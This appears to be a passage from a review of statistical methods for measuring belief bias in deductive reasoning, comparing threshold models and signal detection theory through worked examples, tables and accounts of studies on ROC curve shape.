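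The problem with this translation is that reasoning never leads to a wrong answer in the threshold model, but often does in the mental model account. A person who stops at her first model and accepts an invalid argument has reasoned badly rather than guessed. Winiger and colleagues, who use the threshold model themselves, acknowledge that its detection parameters do not capture such reasoning, and that its effects show up in the guessing parameters instead.

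Suppose, for instance, that nobody ever guesses. Everyone accepts all the valid arguments, and 90% of the invalid ones fit the first model people build. People accept all of these when the conclusion is believable. When it is unbelievable, they look further and find a counterexample half the time, so they accept only 45% of the invalid arguments. Belief here affects only how long people reason. But a threshold model with Dv = 1, Di = 0 and guessing rates of .90 and .45 fits these rates perfectly, and in that model belief affects only guessing. Another perfect fit sets g to 1 and has Di rise from .10 to .55, so that belief affects only reasoning. Varying people's expectations would separate the two interpretations only if we knew how expectations affect someone who does not guess, and we would need a precise version of conclusion filtering to derive that from the mental model account.

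This makes the refutation less secure than Klauer and colleagues claimed. It also makes the account harder to test, because a theory with fallible models and a flexible filter can fit many patterns of answers after the fact.

Klauer and Musch (2005) titled their reply *Accounting for Belief Bias in a Mental Model Framework? No Problem!*, and Garnham and Oakhill headed their postscript "No problem for whom?". Selective processing is itself a theory about mental models, so the disagreement was only about whether an unbelievable conclusion makes people build more models or a different one. The better evidence on this question comes from outside the exchange. A 1999 study by Evans, Handley, Harper and Johnson-Laird, one of the founders of mental model theory, found that people typically build only one model, and Trippas considers this the biggest potential problem for the 1989 account.

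### Adding "I don't know"

Winiger and colleagues found a way to estimate the threshold model without manipulating people's expectations, by letting them answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". In their version, a reasoner who fails to detect an argument's status says "I don't know" with probability n, and otherwise guesses as before. The probability of this answer is therefore (1 − Dv)n for a valid argument and (1 − Di)n for an invalid one. If n is the same for both, dividing the first probability by the second gives (1 − Dv)/(1 − Di), which is the slope of the ROC. The third answer thus provides the information that a single pair of rates lacks.

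They recruited 437 people online and kept 354 after exclusions, such as for answering in under two seconds on average. Each person judged eight syllogisms drawn from 20 difficult forms used in earlier studies. To encourage honest use of the new "I don't know" option, they paid a $0.50 bonus to anyone who got at least 66% of their "yes" and "no" answers right. "I don't know" answers didn't count toward that percentage. They also estimated the parameters with a statistical model that allowed people to differ, instead of pooling everyone's answers.

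The model fitted well, and belief clearly affected guessing. People who had not detected an argument's status guessed "yes" about 70% of the time when the conclusion was believable and about 40% when it was not. The Bayes factor for this difference was between 16 and 232, meaning the data were that many times more probable if the difference exists than if it does not. The value depended on how large a difference the researchers assumed in advance to be plausible.

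Winiger and colleagues could not tell whether belief affected detection. The Bayes factors were all between 1 and 2, and most slightly favoured no difference. Few people chose "I don't know", so the ratio that separates Dv from Di was based on a small number of answers. Winiger and colleagues conclude that any effect of belief on reasoning is probably small, but their data do not rule one out, and Klauer and colleagues had found one with the same basic model.

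## Signal detection measures of accuracy and bias

Signal detection theory (SDT), unlike the threshold model, allows for reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. It assumes that each argument has a strength, meaning how convincing it seems to the reader, and that she accepts the argument if its strength is above her criterion. Her reasoning can make an invalid argument seem strong or a valid one seem weak. Trippas and colleagues treat argument strength as the output of whatever reasoning a person does. The model therefore only measures how well that output separates valid arguments from invalid ones, and does not compete with theories of how people search for counterexamples.

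### Two distributions and one criterion

Valid arguments do not all seem equally strong, because some are harder than others and a reasoner's attention wanders. In the usual version of the model, the strengths of valid arguments are normally distributed with mean μV and standard deviation σV, and those of invalid arguments are normally distributed with mean μI and standard deviation σI. If the reasoner has any ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, μV is higher than μI, but the two distributions usually overlap.

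Call the criterion τ. The hit rate is the share of the valid distribution that lies above τ, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the invalid distribution above it:

- H = Φ((μV − τ)/σV)
- F = Φ((μI − τ)/σI)

Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x. For example, Φ(0) = .50 and Φ(1) = .84.

Strength has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually set μI to 0 and σI to 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which the other distribution has a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation, and the criterion is at 0.5. In a reasoning task, these values give a false-alarm rate of Φ(−0.5) = .31 and a hit rate of Φ(1.5) = .93. Lowering the criterion would raise both rates. To get more hits and fewer false alarms at once, the reasoner has to reduce the overlap between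 the distributions.

### d′ and c

Researchers can run these formulas backwards to get from the observed rates to the distributions. The function z undoes Φ, so z(.84) = 1, z(.50) = 0 and z(.16) = −1. If both standard deviations are 1 and μI is 0, then z(H) = μV − τ and z(F) = −τ. Subtracting one from the other removes the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = μV

So d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who cannot tell valid from invalid arguments, and it has no upper limit. Response bias has a separate measure:

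c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The measure c is the distance from the criterion to the midpoint between the two means. The person leans towards "valid" when c is negative and towards "invalid" when it is positive. In the example, d′ = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 and c = −0.5.

### Three worked examples

The table applies both formulas to two invented examples and to the 1983 experiments.

| Data | Conclusion | F | H | H − F | d′ | c |
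|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | Believable | .69 | .93 | .24 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| | Unbelievable | .31 | .69 | .38 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Example B | Believable | .40 | .60 | .20 | .51 | 0 |
| | Unbelievable | .05 | .25 | .20 | .97 | 1.16 |
| 1983, Experiment 1 | Believable | .92 | .92 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| | Unbelievable | .08 | .46 | .38 | 1.30 | .75 |
| 1983, combined | Believable | .71 | .89 | .18 | .67 | −.89 |
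| | Unbelievable | .10 | .56 | .46 | 1.43 | .57 |

In example A, people discriminate equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion. Belief changes only their criterion, which is 0.5 for unbelievable conclusions and −0.5 for believable ones. The interaction index is still −.14, so a researcher using the traditional analysis would conclude that people reason worse about believable conclusions.

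In example B, the traditional analysis misses a difference in accuracy. The gap between hits and false alarms is .20 in both conditions, so the interaction index is zero, but d′ is almost twice as high for unbelievable conclusions. For believable conclusions, d′ is .51. If people judged these as strictly as unbelievable ones, accepting only 5% of the invalid arguments, they would accept 13% of the valid ones, compared with 25% for unbelievable conclusions.

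The 1983 results show that signal detection analysis does not always remove the interaction. In Experiment 1, d′ is 0 for believable conclusions and about 1.3 for unbelievable ones. In Experiments 2 and 3, it is higher for unbelievable conclusions by .76 and .73. The values of c show that people had a much lower criterion for believable conclusions, but under this model the lower criterion does not account for the whole interaction. Explaining the interaction as pure response bias therefore requires more than d′.

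### The same analysis as a regression

Researchers can get the same result with a small change to the traditional analysis. Validity (V) and believability (B) are again coded as 1 or −1, but k replaces c as the interaction term, since c now stands for bias:

endorsement rate = Φ(m + aV + bB + kVB)

This model is a probit regression. The sum inside the brackets has the same form as the whole formula in the traditional analysis, and Φ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. For the group at (.25, .75), the traditional analysis predicted an impossible hit rate of 1.05, whereas the probit model would predict .93.

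For believable conclusions, z(H) is m + a + b + k and z(F) is m − a + b − k, so d′ is 2a + 2k. For unbelievable conclusions, d′ is 2a − 2k. These differ by 4k, so the validity-by-belief interaction in a probit regression tests whether d′ differs between the two kinds of conclusion. In the combined 1983 data, the interaction term k is −.19, so the difference in d′ is −.76. The belief term b is .73, which is half the difference in c between the two kinds of conclusion.

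Old experiments are easy to re-analyse because any statistics package can fit a probit regression to yes/no answers. An interaction with validity in that regression measures a difference in discriminability only if the distributions for valid and invalid arguments are normal and have equal spreads.

### Rates near 0 and 1

The function z changes fastest near 0 and 1, so d′ can depend heavily on a few answers when acceptance rates are close to either end. In Experiment 1, 22 of the 24 participants accepted the invalid argument with a believable conclusion. If one of them had rejected it, d′ for believable conclusions would have been .23 instead of 0. Two participants accepted the invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. If only one had, d′ for unbelievable conclusions would have risen from about 1.3 to 1.6, and if nobody had, it would have been infinite. A change from 12 acceptances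 to 13 moves z by only .10. If all the answers were independent, the difference in d′ between believable and unbelievable conclusions would be a little under two standard errors from zero.

Infinite values are common when researchers compute d′ for each person, since someone who judges only a few arguments of each kind can easily accept all or none of them. Researchers use two main corrections:

- The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of valid and of invalid arguments, whether or not any rate is extreme.
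- The 1/(2N) rule changes only the extreme rates. With N arguments of a kind, it replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N).

Under the log-linear rule, the highest possible d′ depends on the length of the test. A person who correctly judges four valid and four invalid arguments has an adjusted hit rate of .90 and an adjusted false-alarm rate of .10, which gives a d′ of 2.56. With 16 of each, a perfect score gives 3.78.

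Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of true d′, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear rule always underestimated d′, but its error was usually smaller than that of the 1/(2N) rule, which could err in either direction. Both rules did worse when the criterion was extreme. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of .95 and 100 trials, the average estimate under the 1/(2N) rule was .56.

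This matters for belief bias because people often have very different criteria for believable and unbelievable conclusions. If they accept nearly every believable conclusion, a correction can shrink d′ much more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, making people seem to reason worse about the believable ones. Hautus recommends avoiding corrections where possible, for instance by collecting confidence ratings and merging neighbouring categories until no rate is 0 or 1.

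### When the spreads differ

If valid arguments vary more or less in strength than invalid ones, d′ changes with the criterion. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, illustrate this with a person trying to detect a faint image. The strength of the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when no image is present, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 when one is. d′ is .67 with a strict criterion of 1 and .33 with a criterion of 0. With a lenient criterion of −1, the hit and false-alarm rates are both .84, so d′ is 0, although the person can still tell the two situations apart.

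Researchers who allow for unequal spreads use d_a, which divides the distance between the means by a kind of average of the two standard deviations:

d_a = √2 × (μV − μI)/√(σV² + σI²)

For the image detector, d_a is .39 wherever the criterion is. When the spreads are equal, d_a is the same as d′.

To calculate d_a from hits and false alarms, a researcher needs the ratio of the spreads, s = σI/σV. Plotting z(H) against z(F) turns the curved ROC into a straight line with slope s:

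d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

If the spreads are equal, the slope is 1. One pair of rates gives only one point, which is not enough to find the slope, just as one pair was not enough for the threshold model.

Unequal spreads of argument strength could explain the 1983 interaction. In the combined data, a single ROC passes through the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions if the spread is about 1.7 times as large for valid arguments as for invalid ones. On that curve, d_a is 1.10 in both conditions, and belief changes only the criterion. This does not show that the spreads differ that much, since some curve of this family would pass through almost any two such points.

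The experiment by Dube and colleagues in which belief played no part gives another reason for caution about d′. It was .37 in the group told to expect mostly valid arguments and .62 in the group told to expect mostly invalid ones. Either the instructions made people reason worse, or d′ did not fully remove the effect of their criterion. The difference was smaller for real beliefs, .80 against .94.

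Heit and Rotello tested d′ by resampling reasoning data. Trippas and colleagues report that d′ led to the same wrong conclusions as the interaction index in many cases and was wrong only slightly less often overall. Both groups agree that this is a serious problem if the spreads are unequal, but Trippas and colleagues found no systematic inequality when they allowed for differences among people and problems.

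### From six ratings to five points

Researchers usually get more than one point on the ROC curve by asking people how confident they are. If someone answers "valid" or "invalid" and then rates her confidence from 1 to 3, the two responses combine into a six-point scale, from 1 (very sure it is invalid) to 6 (very sure it is valid). SDT models these ratings with five criteria instead of one. She answers 6 if the argument's strength is above the highest criterion, 5 if it is between the highest and the next, and so on down to 1.

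Each criterion gives a point on the ROC. The first point is the hit rate and false-alarm rate when only ratings of 6 count as "valid" and all others count as "invalid". For the second point, 5 and 6 count as "valid", for the third, 4 to 6, and so on. Counting all six ratings as "valid" always gives (1, 1), so six ratings give five useful points.

Stanislaw and Todorov illustrated the method with made-up data for one person. The table presents their two kinds of trial as 50 valid and 25 invalid arguments.

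| Ratings counted as "valid" | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 0 | .36 | .02 (corrected from 0) | 1.70 |
| 5–6 | 30 | 7 | .60 | .28 | .84 |
| 4–6 | 38 | 10 | .76 | .40 | .96 |
| 3–6 | 46 | 11 | .92 | .44 | 1.56 |
| 2–6 | 50 | 17 | .99 (corrected from 1) | .68 | 1.86 |

The third row matches the person's ordinary yes/no answer, because ratings of 4 and above mean "valid". A researcher with only yes/no data would have only this row and would report a d′ of .96.

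When the unequal-spread model is fitted to these data by computer, the estimated slope is 1.28, so the strengths of invalid arguments vary 1.28 times as much as those of valid ones. The value of d_a is 1.32. This inequality explains only part of the wide variation in d′ down the table, although Stanislaw and Todorov attribute the variation to it. On the fitted curve, d′ would rise steadily from about .95 in the first row to 1.65 in the last, but the actual values start high, fall and rise again. With 25 invalid arguments, much of this irregularity must be chance, and the 1.70 in the first row depends on the correction for a rate of 0.

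Fitting an ordinary regression line to the five points can misestimate the slope because it treats the false-alarm rates as if they had no sampling error. In the example it gives a slope of .99, which would wrongly imply equal spreads, while predicting false alarms from hits gives 1.23. Specialised programs avoid the problem by finding the distributions and criteria that make the observed ratings most probable.

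A program that fits the unequal-variance model to six-point ratings estimates seven parameters: five criteria, plus the mean and standard deviation of the valid distribution. The ratings supply ten independent proportions, five for valid and five for invalid arguments. Because there are more proportions than parameters, the model can fit badly, whereas d′ and c always fit a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates exactly.

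### Other ways to get an ROC

An ROC built from confidence ratings is called a rating ROC. Researchers can also build a binary ROC from yes/no answers by varying people's willingness to say "valid" across conditions. Klauer and colleagues did this by changing what they told people to expect. Researchers can also change the payoffs, for instance by fining people more for accepting an invalid argument than for rejecting a valid one. Each condition adds only one point to the curve, so a binary ROC requires many more answers than a rating ROC.

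Miyoshi and colleagues used response times instead of confidence ratings. They assumed that people are more certain when they answer faster, whether the answer is "yes" or "no". Sorting answers from the fastest "yes" through the slowest answers to the fastest "no" gives a scale like the one from confidence ratings. They tested this on 11 datasets from 1,152 people who judged whether an image was present. The average d_a was 1.36 from response times and 1.43 from confidence ratings, and people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. The average d′ from the yes/no answers alone was 1.85.

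The method did not work for memory tests, where response times contained much less information about accuracy and d_a came out too low. Miyoshi and colleagues suggest that people sometimes reach the right answer after a long search of memory. People who judge syllogisms may also get some answers right by thinking for longer, so the method may not work for reasoning either.

### The area under the curve

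d′ and d_a are hard to interpret on their own. The area under the ROC is easier to interpret because it also corresponds to the proportion of correct answers in a two-alternative forced-choice task, where a person sees a valid and an invalid argument side by side and has to say which one is valid. According to SDT, she picks the argument that seems stronger, so she needs no criterion. If she does not favour one side, the proportion she gets right equals the area under her yes/no ROC.

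The area under the ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid argument seems stronger than a randomly chosen invalid one. If the strength of an invalid argument is used as the criterion, the hit rate is the probability that a valid argument seems stronger than that invalid one. The area under the ROC is the average of these hit rates over all invalid arguments. This holds even if the strengths are not normally distributed.

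With normal distributions, the difference between the two strengths is also normal. Its mean is μV − μI and its variance is σV² + σI², so the probability that it is above zero is:

A_z = Φ(d_a/√2)

A value of .5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect discrimination. If the spreads are equal, d′ can replace d_a, and a d′ of 1 then corresponds to 76% correct in a forced-choice task. The combined 1983 figures correspond to 68% for believable conclusions and 84% for unbelievable ones.

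Researchers can also compute the area under the ROC by joining its points with straight lines, but this misses the space between the lines and the curve and usually underestimates discriminability. Others use A′, which estimates the area from a single pair of rates without assuming normal distributions. Bias still affects A′, which ranges from .72 to .88 across the five rows of the ratings example. *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* compares many measures on one set of discrimination data that included confidence ratings, and reports that those based on the area under the full ROC were the most consistent.

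### New versions of the three belief bias indices

Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, replaced the traditional logic, belief and interaction indices with signal detection versions. They also needed a measure of bias for unequal spreads, c_a, which equals c when s is 1:

c_a = −√2 × s/(√(1 + s²) × (1 + s)) × [z(H) + z(F)]

They computed all three indices for each of 76 students, who judged 64 syllogisms and rated their confidence in every answer.

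| Index | How to compute it | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| SDT logic | d_a for all arguments together | .71 |
| SDT belief | c_a for unbelievable − c_a for believable | .14 − (−.62) = .76 |
| SDT interaction | d_a for unbelievable − d_a for believable | .76 − .57 = .19 |

Here a positive interaction means better discrimination for unbelievable conclusions, so its sign is the reverse of the traditional index's. The students were clearly more willing to accept believable conclusions, and they discriminated slightly better when the conclusion was unbelievable (p = .006, Bayes factor 4.8). This difference in discrimination is equivalent to about 70% versus 66% correct in a forced-choice task, much smaller than in 1983.

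The study mainly set out to test whether a hard-to-read font makes people think more carefully. Half the students read the syllogisms in small, light grey, italic script. One earlier study had found that such fonts improved reasoning and another had found no effect, but both had scored the percentage of correct answers. With the new indices, students who read the hard font did worse (d_a of .51, against .92 for the others), and the font had no clear effect on belief bias. Crane describes a later set of 16 experiments on hard-to-read fonts in which the only consistent effect was slower answers, so the harm to accuracy may not be general either.

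Trippas and colleagues say the main advantage of their indices is a lower risk of finding a difference that does not exist. They did not measure that risk themselves, but relied on Heit and Rotello's simulations, which showed high error rates for the traditional indices. How much the new indices help depends on how well researchers can estimate s for each person, and this study had little data per person. For each kind of conclusion, a student judged 16 valid and 16 invalid arguments, and the program had to estimate seven parameters from those 32 ratings.

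In 12 of the 228 fits, the student had used too few of the ratings for the program to estimate s, so the researchers assumed equal spreads and used d′ and c. The model fitted badly (p < .05) in another 8, fewer than the 11 or so expected by chance if the model were right. However, a test with so few answers would detect only large errors.

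## Whether reasoning ROCs are curved or straight

Difference scores are correct if reasoning ROCs are straight lines with a slope of 1. The threshold model allows straight lines of other slopes, and d_a assumes a curve. The choice among them therefore depends on the shape of observed ROCs. Dube and colleagues reported in 2010 that reasoning ROCs are curved. Klauer and Kellen replied a year later that the curves could come from how people use a confidence scale.

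### Three experiments with confidence ratings

In all three of their experiments, Dube and colleagues asked people to judge each syllogism "valid" or "invalid" and then rate their confidence, which gave a rating ROC as well as the usual endorsement rates. Experiment 1 used abstract syllogisms and gave people false hints about how many were valid. Experiment 2 was an ordinary belief bias experiment. Experiment 3 also varied believability, and its conservative, neutral and liberal conditions were meant to change how readily people said "valid". In one of the experiments, the researchers also built an ROC from people's different expectations about how many arguments were valid.

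Trippas and colleagues later re-analysed Experiments 2 and 3 and reported the sample sizes. In Experiment 2, 38 people each judged eight syllogisms of each of the four kinds. In Experiment 3, the three conditions had 21, 24 and 27 people, who each judged 16 syllogisms of each kind.

All the ROCs were curved. In Experiment 2, an analysis of variance on the endorsement rates showed the usual effects, including the interaction. But the rating ROCs for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on the same curve, with the believable points further to the right.

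According to Trippas, the researchers checked this impression by fitting the unequal-variance signal detection model to the ratings, with separate discriminability and criteria for the two kinds of conclusion. Forcing discriminability to be the same for both did not make the fit significantly worse, but forcing the criteria to be the same did.

Dube and colleagues concluded that belief bias is only a response bias, and that the interaction appears because analysis of variance assumes straight ROCs. If they are right, most theories of belief bias explain an effect that does not exist. They thought their data favoured theories in which people respond to a graded sense of argument strength, such as Chater and Oaksford's probability heuristics model, where people judge syllogisms with simple rules based on probability.

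The finding of equal discriminability is less secure than the finding of a curve. Experiment 2 produced 304 answers for each kind of argument, so even if all were independent, the standard error of the difference in d′ between believable and unbelievable conclusions would be about .16. An experiment of this size would usually fail to detect a true difference of .2, about what the font study found in d_a.

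Belief can affect reasoning even if ROCs are curved. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde used the same ROC method and found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones.

### What yes/no answers leave open

A straight line and a curve fit the endorsement rates from Experiment 2 equally well, since both pass exactly through the two observed points. In the table, the line is a threshold model with Dv = .48 and Di = .16, and the curve is a signal detection model with d_a = .93 and s = .82.

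| False-alarm rate | Hit rate on the line | Hit rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| .05 | .51 | .31 |
| .15 | .57 | .50 |
| .32 (observed, unbelievable) | .68 | .68 |
| .46 | .77 | .78 |
| .61 (observed, believable) | .86 | .86 |
| .80 | .98 | .94 |

Between the observed points, the line and the curve are only about one percentage point apart. A researcher would need nearly 5,000 answers to valid arguments to make a gap that small twice its standard error. The two models differ much more for people who hardly ever say "valid". If they accepted 5% of invalid arguments, they would accept 51% of valid ones according to the line and 31% according to the curve.

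In both models, belief changes only response bias. In the straight-line model, detection is the same for both kinds of conclusion, and people who fail to detect whether an argument is valid guess "valid" 73% of the time when the conclusion is believable and 38% when it is not. Winiger and colleagues estimated almost the same guessing rates (about 70% and 40%) from their "I don't know" experiment. The shape of the ROC therefore does not prove whether belief affects reasoning, but it does determine how far apart two points have to be to show a difference in discriminability.

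### The reply from Klauer and Kellen

Klauer and Kellen re-analysed the data from Dube and colleagues as well as older data. They found that ROCs were straight when they came from yes/no answers, which most studies of belief bias collect. The threshold model from 2000 described the older data significantly better than the signal detection model did, and the data from Dube and colleagues somewhat better.

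They also reported that the signal detection model did not fit the new data. The test of equal discriminability compared two versions of that model. If neither version describes the data, finding that they do about equally well is weak evidence about reasoning.

Klauer and Kellen found the new data consistent with misinterpreted necessity, the theory that people fall back on belief when a conclusion is possible but not necessary. They also concluded that belief bias is more than a response bias. These conclusions are compatible because a bias confined to invalid arguments counts as a difference in discriminability.

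### How guessing can produce a curved ROC

The threshold model predicts straight ROCs for yes/no answers. It also predicts straight ROCs for confidence ratings if people always choose the highest confidence when they detect whether an argument is valid. If they sometimes choose a lower rating, the rating ROC can be curved.

The reasoner from the section on threshold models detects 40% of valid arguments and 20% of invalid ones, and otherwise guesses "valid" half the time. When she guesses, she gives the ratings 1 to 6 with probabilities .1, .2, .2, .2, .2 and .1. If she is always certain when she detects an argument's status, she rates detected valid arguments 6 and detected invalid ones 1. Her hit rate for ratings of 6 is then .4 + .6 × .1 = .46, and her false-alarm rate is .8 × .1 = .08.

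Now suppose that she is sometimes less sure, or that she dislikes using the ends of the scale. She gives a rating of 6 to half of the valid arguments she detects, 5 to 30% and 4 to 20%. For the invalid arguments she detects, the corresponding ratings are 1, 2 and 3.

| Ratings counted as "valid" | Always certain (F, H) | Sometimes less sure (F, H) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | (.08, .46) | (.08, .26) |
| 5–6 | (.24, .58) | (.24, .50) |
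| 4–6 | (.40, .70) | (.40, .70) |
| 3–6 | (.56, .82) | (.60, .82) |
| 2–6 | (.72, .94) | (.82, .94) |

The points in the middle column lie exactly on the line H = .4 + .75F. Those in the right-hand column form a curve that is steep at first and then flattens. A signal detection model with nearly equal spreads and a d_a of about .72 matches all five hit rates to within three percentage points, so someone who saw only the ratings would have good reason to think that the reasoner has a continuous sense of argument strength, although she does not.

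The third row shows that her yes/no answers are the same in both cases. If she became more or less willing to guess "valid", her yes/no answers would move along the straight line no matter how she used the confidence scale. This is why Klauer and Kellen gave so much weight to yes/no answers.

### Whether the threshold model fits too easily

Their explanation makes the threshold model harder to refute. In the example, nine parameters describe how the reasoner uses the scale: five for guesses, two for detected valid arguments and two for detected invalid ones. With Dv and Di, the model has 11 parameters for ten independent proportions, so it can fit a very wide range of rating ROCs.

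Researchers can restrict the threshold model by assuming, for example, that people rate the arguments they detect in the same way whether or not the conclusion is believable. The model would then have 18 parameters to fit 20 proportions, while the unequal-variance signal detection model has 14.

Dube and colleagues answered Klauer and Kellen on this point in 2011 with model-recovery simulations. In these simulations, researchers generate artificial data from each model in turn, fit both models to the data and count how often the wrong one fits better. A very flexible model will often fit better even on data it did not generate, because it can also fit the random noise. Dube and colleagues found that the threshold model was the more flexible one and attributed its better fit to this. They kept their conclusion that belief bias is only a response bias.

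The simulations are a good answer to the claim that the threshold model fits the new ratings somewhat better, but a weaker answer to the claim about older yes/no data. With three groups who expect different numbers of valid arguments, the threshold model and the signal detection model (with a mean, a spread and three criteria) each have five parameters for six endorsement rates. The threshold model therefore no longer has an obvious advantage, although models with equal numbers of parameters can still differ in flexibility.

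Kellen and Dubé, from opposite sides of the debate, later worked together on the 2018 re-analysis by Trippas and colleagues. It used signal detection theory but described threshold models as another approach that researchers could successfully adopt.

### Why binary ROCs are hard to collect

Binary ROCs would be the obvious way to decide whether reasoning ROCs are curved or straight, since they do not involve a confidence scale, but Trippas and colleagues explain why they are difficult to use.

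One problem is that people do not change their criterion enough. In Experiment 1, one group was told that 85% of the arguments were valid. If that had been true, they could have got 85% right by always saying "valid". They said it 73% of the time, and their hit and false-alarm rates (.79 and .67) would have given them 72% right. Another group was told that 15% were valid. If that had been true, they could have got 85% right by rejecting everything. They accepted 43% of the arguments, and their rates (.55 and .31) would have given them 67%.

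This is reasonable, since the experimenters asked people to reason and half of the arguments were valid. But it leaves the ROC points in the middle of the graph, where a line and a curve are hard to tell apart. The false-alarm rates in Experiment 1 were .31 and .67, almost the same range as in Experiment 2, where the two models differ by about one percentage point.

The other problem, raised earlier, is that expectations may change how carefully people check. If those who expect few valid arguments check more carefully, their point will be too high, and a curved ROC can look straight. Suppose d′ is 1.3 in a strict group, 1.0 in a neutral group and .7 in a lenient group, with false-alarm rates of .16, .31 and .50. The hit rates will be .62, .69 and .76. These three points lie within about one percentage point of a straight line, although signal detection theory is correct for every group.

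A straight ROC can also look curved. Suppose the true ROC is the line H = F + .4, but people in the two extreme groups check less carefully, so that their H exceeds their F by only .3. The points might then be (.1, .4), (.3, .7) and (.6, .9), which look like a curve.

Rating ROCs avoid both problems because each person gives all the ratings under the same instructions. However, Trippas and colleagues note a suggestion that asking for confidence may change how people decide. The "I don't know" answers that Winiger and colleagues collected cannot show whether ROCs are curved or straight either, because their analysis assumes the threshold model, and therefore straight ROCs.

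### The same dispute about memory

Psychologists who study recognition memory have debated whether ROCs are curved or straight for longer than reasoning researchers have, and with far more data. In a recognition test, people study a list of words and then judge whether each word in a second set was on the list. The threshold model assumes that people either remember a word or guess, while signal detection theory assumes that words vary in how familiar they seem. Memory ROCs built from confidence ratings are usually curved.

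Bröder and Schütz (2009), in *Recognition ROCs are curvilinear – or are they?*, argued that rating ROCs cannot refute the threshold model and that researchers should use ROCs from changes in bias. The threshold model fitted their ROCs of this kind about as well as signal detection theory did. Dube and Rotello (2012) disagreed in *Binary ROCs in perception and recognition memory are curved*. Kellen, Klauer and Bröder (2013) then compared the models on a larger collection of binary ROCs in *Recognition memory models and binary-response ROCs*, using a method that penalises a model for flexibility. The threshold model did better on data from individual people. Flexibility therefore could not explain its good fit to those data, although Dube and colleagues had given that explanation for its good fit to reasoning data.

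Partly because these comparisons depend on so many assumptions, Kellen and Klauer looked for tests that do not require strengths to follow any particular distribution. In *Discrete-state and continuous models of recognition memory* (2014), they asked people to rank several words, only one of which had been on the studied list, by how likely each was to have been on it. If a person ranks three words and does not put the studied word first, then according to the threshold model she did not remember it, because she would have ranked it first if she had. She must then have guessed where to rank it, so she is just as likely to rank it second after studying it briefly as after studying it thoroughly.

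Signal detection theory predicts instead that, when the studied word is not ranked first, it will come second more often if it was well studied than if it was poorly studied, because a well-studied word usually seems familiar even when another word happens to seem more so. With normal distributions and equal spreads, for example, the studied word would come second in 69% of these cases if d′ were 1, and in 83% if d′ were 2. Other distributions would give different percentages, but the predicted rise does not depend on normality. The results of both of Kellen and Klauer's experiments agreed with signal detection theory.

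The dispute continued. *Signal detection and threshold modeling of confidence-rating ROCs* (2015), by the same two researchers, applied another test with minimal assumptions to published confidence ratings and found them consistent with a threshold model. Perhaps people have a graded sense of familiarity but reduce it to a few categories when they rate their confidence.

Evidence since then has increasingly favoured signal detection theory. In *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) derived the theory's implications for different kinds of memory test, again without assuming normal distributions. They tested five of its main properties, including the absence of a threshold, and concluded that it has a strong empirical foundation. More recent advice on measuring memory, including from Brady and colleagues and from Levi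 and colleagues, also favours signal detection measures.

The results for memory make curved ROCs more plausible for reasoning but do not prove that reasoning ROCs are curved. A person who has worked out a proof that a conclusion follows may be in a state much like detection, and people seldom recognise a word that way. Memory researchers can also collect hundreds of answers from each person, but few people will judge hundreds of syllogisms carefully. The ranking test would suit reasoning well because researchers could ask people to rank one valid and two invalid arguments without changing their expectations or collecting confidence ratings.

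### Conditional arguments

Not every reasoning ROC made from ratings is curved. In *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT*, Trippas, Verde and colleagues (2014) studied arguments based on causal "if … then" statements, such as "If healthy foods are cheaper, then more people will eat healthy foods". Four inferences are possible from such a statement.

| Type | Inference | What people learn | Conclusion | Valid? |
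|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | Modus ponens | Healthy foods are cheaper | More people will eat them | Yes |
| Affirmation | Affirming the consequent | More people eat healthy foods | Healthy foods are cheaper | No |
| Denial | Modus tollens | Fewer people eat healthy foods | Healthy foods are not cheaper | Yes |
| Denial | Denying the antecedent | Healthy foods are not cheaper | Fewer people will eat them | No |

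The two invalid inferences fail because people might eat more healthy food for some other reason, such as a health campaign.

Some of the statements were believable, such as that UK petrol prices will rise if oil prices continue to rise. Others were unbelievable, such as that less Arctic ice will melt if global temperatures rise. As in the syllogism experiments of Dube and colleagues, the points for believable and unbelievable statements lay on the same ROC, with the believable ones further to the right.

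But when the researchers combined all the valid inferences and all the invalid ones, the ROC was straight. A straight line explained 99.9% of the variation in the points, and allowing the line to bend did not improve the fit (p = .78). At face value, this counts against signal detection theory.

The researchers then analyzed affirmation and denial separately, and both ROCs were curved. For affirmation, a straight line explained 96% of the variation and a curve explained 99.99%. For denial, the figures were 98% and 99.99%. Both improvements were significant.

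The affirmation curve was above the diagonal, which means people accepted modus ponens more often than the invalid affirmation inference. The denial curve was below the diagonal because people accepted the invalid denial inference more often than the valid one. Each point on the combined ROC averages a point from each curve, and this largely cancelled out the bends. Trippas and colleagues concluded that people treat affirmation and denial differently, which the main theories of conditional reasoning do not predict. They also noted earlier theoretical work showing that a mixture of processes can produce straight ROCs even when signal detection theory is right about each process.

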